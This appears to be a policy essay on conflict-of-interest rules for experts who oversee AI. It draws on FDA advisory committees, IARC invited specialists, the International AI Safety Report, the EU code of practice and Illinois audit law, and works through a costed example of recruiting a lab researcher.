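The test for outside advisers is vague. When the FDA replaced an earlier set of waiver criteria, it acknowledged that staff had found them hard to apply consistently because they left so much to staff discretion. Under the new guidance, someone whose family had more than $50,000 in disqualifying interests would generally not take part, "regardless of the need for her expertise" (FDA, 2008). An AI researcher with $14 million in shares would hold 280 times that limit.

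Congress also limited the number of waivers in 2007, but removed the limit in 2012. Earlier that year, Pink Sheet's *Conflict Of Interest Rules Get Clean Sweep In House Draft User Fee Bill* (2012) reported that a single sentence in a House draft would end the limit.

Federal agencies can avoid these rules by appointing someone as a "representative", who speaks openly for an industry or another group. The criminal law doesn't apply to representatives because nobody expects them to be impartial. The FDA's drug committees usually include a nonvoting industry representative. The arrangement is honest as long as everyone remembers whom the representative speaks for.

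### The balance rule

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed. The law doesn't define balance, and some judges have doubted that a court can enforce the requirement. But in 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law, partly because all of its members came from law enforcement.

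Critics could make a similar complaint about the president's science council, since ten of its 13 listed members are technology executives, founders or investors and the White House has asked it about AI risk. The government could answer that the council advises on all of science and that its members compete with one another. The balance rule is therefore a weak protection for AI policy. It also concerns members' viewpoints, not their financial interests, so a committee with equal numbers of industry optimists and pessimists could satisfy it even if they all owned shares.

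### The cancer agency's invited specialists

IARC has more precise rules for experts with conflicts of interest. A working group of scientists without conflicts meets for about eight days to review the evidence on a substance and agree how strongly it suggests a cancer hazard. The agency can also bring in a few "invited specialists", who have critical knowledge but also a conflict serious enough to keep them out of the evaluation.

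| Participant | Writes text | Joins discussions | Joins the evaluation | Can chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only on how people are exposed | Yes | No | No |
| Observer | No | Only when the chair allows | No | No |

Invited specialists can't draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data. But a chemist from a company that makes a solvent can write about where workers breathe it in, which the chemist may know better than anyone. The equivalent would be an engineer from an AI lab who explains how a model's safeguards work, and perhaps drafts that description, but leaves the room before the testers decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

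IARC's rule covers more than industry ties. For its 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate, the agency invited as a specialist Christopher Portier, a retired government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon after the meeting, he began consulting for lawyers suing glyphosate's maker. The agency now expects working group members to avoid related paid work until it publishes the full volume, about nine months after a meeting. Extending this expectation to specialists would make sense.

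Industry groups dislike the system. The American Chemistry Council complains that IARC relegates experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status, apparently because it assumes they must have conflicts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, accuses the agency of failing to police ideological and professional conflicts. This criticism is somewhat unfair because the agency asks participants to declare public statements and positions as well as financial interests. The foundation's complaint about secrecy is stronger. IARC keeps the working group's deliberations and early drafts private, so outsiders can't check whether a specialist's remarks changed the evaluation.

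### Company comments on the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain, keeps company staff even further from the text. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers use comments "where appropriate" and keep full discretion over the content.

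The 2026 edition names 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none of its listed writers works for a company that develops frontier models. Companies can therefore correct mistakes about their own systems but can't insist on softer wording. Government nominees on the panel had a stronger position, at least at first. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final say, but panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

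Those rules also called for openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 list of contributors gives their employers but not their shareholdings, so readers can't tell whether an "independent" writer still owns part of a lab. The categories are also loose, since NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, appears among the civil society reviewers. The UN's climate panel publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Doing the same here would let readers see which changes each company requested and whether they were made.

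### The chairs of the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice sets out how companies that develop general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, so its drafters had more influence over companies than people who write a scientific report do. The *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) from the European Commission's AI Office asked for chairs and vice-chairs with no financial or other interest that could affect their independence. Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests and promise to act in the public interest. The office warned them that it might publish their declarations. It didn't pay the chairs and vice-chairs, although they had to work every week for about eight months, with some intensive periods.

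The AI Office appointed 13 people to lead the drafting. Companies could comment on drafts along with nearly 1,000 other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them more access than campaigners had. To limit this advantage, the office planned to share the minutes with all participants, who could then challenge a company's claims before the next draft.

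Vetting the chairs didn't settle every complaint. The Commission had hired two consultancies and a think tank to support the drafting, and Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were complaining to the Ombudsman that these contractors had conflicts of interest. The contractors didn't have the chairs' authority over the text, but someone who summarises hundreds of comments for a busy, unpaid chair can decide which comments the chair notices. An institute should therefore vet its support staff too.

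The Commission was much stricter with the code's chairs than with Snabe, who is also unpaid. The difference makes some sense, since the chairs were writing rules that companies would have to follow, while he is promoting a technology.

### Auditors under the Illinois law

In July 2026, Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

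To keep audits independent, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the result. The audit firm must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its report must name the people who did the audit, list any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the firm manages such conflicts. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it can redact trade secrets and some other sensitive details.

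The law seems to treat firms and individuals differently. An audit firm can't own shares in the developer, but if one of its employees used to work there and kept their shares, the firm may only have to list them. The law also doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years, or make auditors wait before they take a job with a client. American financial law is stricter. Lead auditors of listed companies must rotate off a client after five years, and audit staff generally have to wait a year before becoming a senior finance executive at a client.

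The larger problem is that the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose a different one next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories in Gujarat, India, chose their own pollution auditors as usual. Other factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain most of the improvement. Still, Illinois could try something similar by collecting the fees itself and assigning the auditors.

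### One researcher and three jobs

Suppose a US government safety institute wants to recruit a research lead from a large lab. She earns $500,000 a year and owns $2 million of the lab's shares. She also has $3 million in unvested shares, which she will receive only if she stays at the lab, at a rate of $1 million a year. The institute would pay her $200,000 a year as its head or as an evaluator, or a small daily fee as a part-time adviser. These figures are invented.

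Unvested shares are the most awkward conflict to resolve because an AI lab employee who joins a public safety initiative can't sell them. If she resigns, she normally loses them. If the lab gives them to her early as a parting gift, she may feel grateful to it, and federal rules can bar her from cases involving the lab for two years. If she takes leave and keeps her right to the shares, she still has a stake in the lab's future.

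As head, she would approve test plans and reports for every lab, so she couldn't avoid her conflict by missing a few meetings. She should resign from her lab, sell her vested shares and give up the unvested ones. For her first year, she would generally have to leave cases involving her old lab to a deputy, unless an ethics official let her take part. She should also accept a cooling-off period after she leaves the post, since nearly all her likely future employers would be companies she had overseen.

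Compared with staying at the lab, a two-year term would cost her $2 million in shares and $600,000 in salary. A further year's ban on working for any lab would cost her up to $1.5 million more, less whatever she earned elsewhere. The institute would lose her judgement on one important lab for a year. It might lose her altogether, which would matter if she was the best candidate, but the head of an institute can get much of their technical knowledge from the staff. Collin Burns's four days in the American post suggest that these terms should be settled before the announcement.

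As an evaluator, she would give up the same money but gain less influence. She should still sell her shares, because a harsh report on a rival could raise their value, and she shouldn't judge her old lab's models for at least a year. If the institute tests five labs equally, she can work normally on four-fifths of its cases, but she knows the most about the remaining fifth. The institute can still use some of that knowledge by treating her as an invited specialist in those cases. She could tell the team how the lab's safeguards work and which tests its models have probably seen before, as far as her confidentiality agreement allows, and leave the scoring to others.

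As an adviser, she could keep her job and all her shares. The institute should publish her interests, withhold rivals' confidential results from her, and not let her vote or help write conclusions. It should also hear from a sceptic who has seen the same evidence. The role would take her a few days a year. The institute would get the most current knowledge, but only what her employer let her share, and it would need staff who knew what to ask.

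| Role | Main tools | Cost to her | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Resignation, divestment, a year's recusal from her old lab's cases, cooling-off | About $2.6 million over two years, and up to $1.5 million for a year's cooling-off | Her judgement on one lab for a year, and perhaps the candidate herself |
| Evaluator | Resignation, divestment, a year's recusal from judging her old lab | About $2.6 million over two years | Part of what she knows about the lab she knows best |
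| Adviser | Disclosure, no vote, no drafting of conclusions, an opposed expert | A few days a year | Whatever her employer won't let her share |

The choice of model matters most for the adviser. The shares she already owns are worth 40 times the FDA's 2008 ceiling. An institute that copied the FDA's rules would therefore generally exclude her from its meetings, while one that copied IARC's could still hear everything she was free to share.

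### Whether strict rules exclude nearly everyone competent

Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab, taken its money or owned its shares, so critics of strict rules worry that a safety body would have to choose from people who know too little. The FDA's experience partly supports this worry. Up to 24% of the seats on its advisory committees were vacant in the 2012 financial year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, and senior officials blamed strict conflict rules for making it hard to recruit. The agency issued six conflict-of-interest waivers for one three-day meeting on cancer drugs. Cooper and Riskind also found that committee members were less expert after Congress tightened the rules.

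Auditors could be even scarcer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that AI has no standard audit method and no class of qualified auditors, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Its members have an interest in avoiding audits, but the point is fair. Illinois has given the profession until 2028 to develop, and guaranteed demand for audits should help it grow.

The FDA's conflict rules may not have been the main cause of its vacancies, though. When Congress loosened the rules in 2012, Pink Sheet wrote that this could help fill seats but might not change the agency's practices much. RPM Report's *CDER Advisory Committee Staffing Improves, But Trouble Spots Remain* found that the agency had apparently dealt with most of the vacancies. The journal still described it as uncertain whether looser rules and a new recruitment drive would help, so much of the improvement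 may have come before either had an effect.

The AI bodies with strict rules have managed to find people. The EU recruited 13 chairs and vice-chairs who met its independence test and worked unpaid, and the International AI Safety Report has more than 30 writers. But the pool of independent experts is not very large. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, and Marietje Schaake, one of its senior advisers, both also chaired working groups for the EU code. If the same few experts fill every important post, their opinions and blind spots will have a lot of influence too.

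Both groups also worked mainly with documents. Professors can judge published evidence and write clear rules without having trained a frontier model, but they may struggle to find a hidden weakness in one. The objection is therefore quite weak for people who chair bodies or write reports, but much stronger for people who test models.

An institute can't easily solve this by paying people for what they give up. Compensating ten researchers like the one in the example, at $2.6 million each, would cost $26 million, more than twice the American centre's regular yearly budget. An institute could instead recruit people earlier in their careers, who usually have less equity to lose, and use senior lab staff as non-voting advisers.
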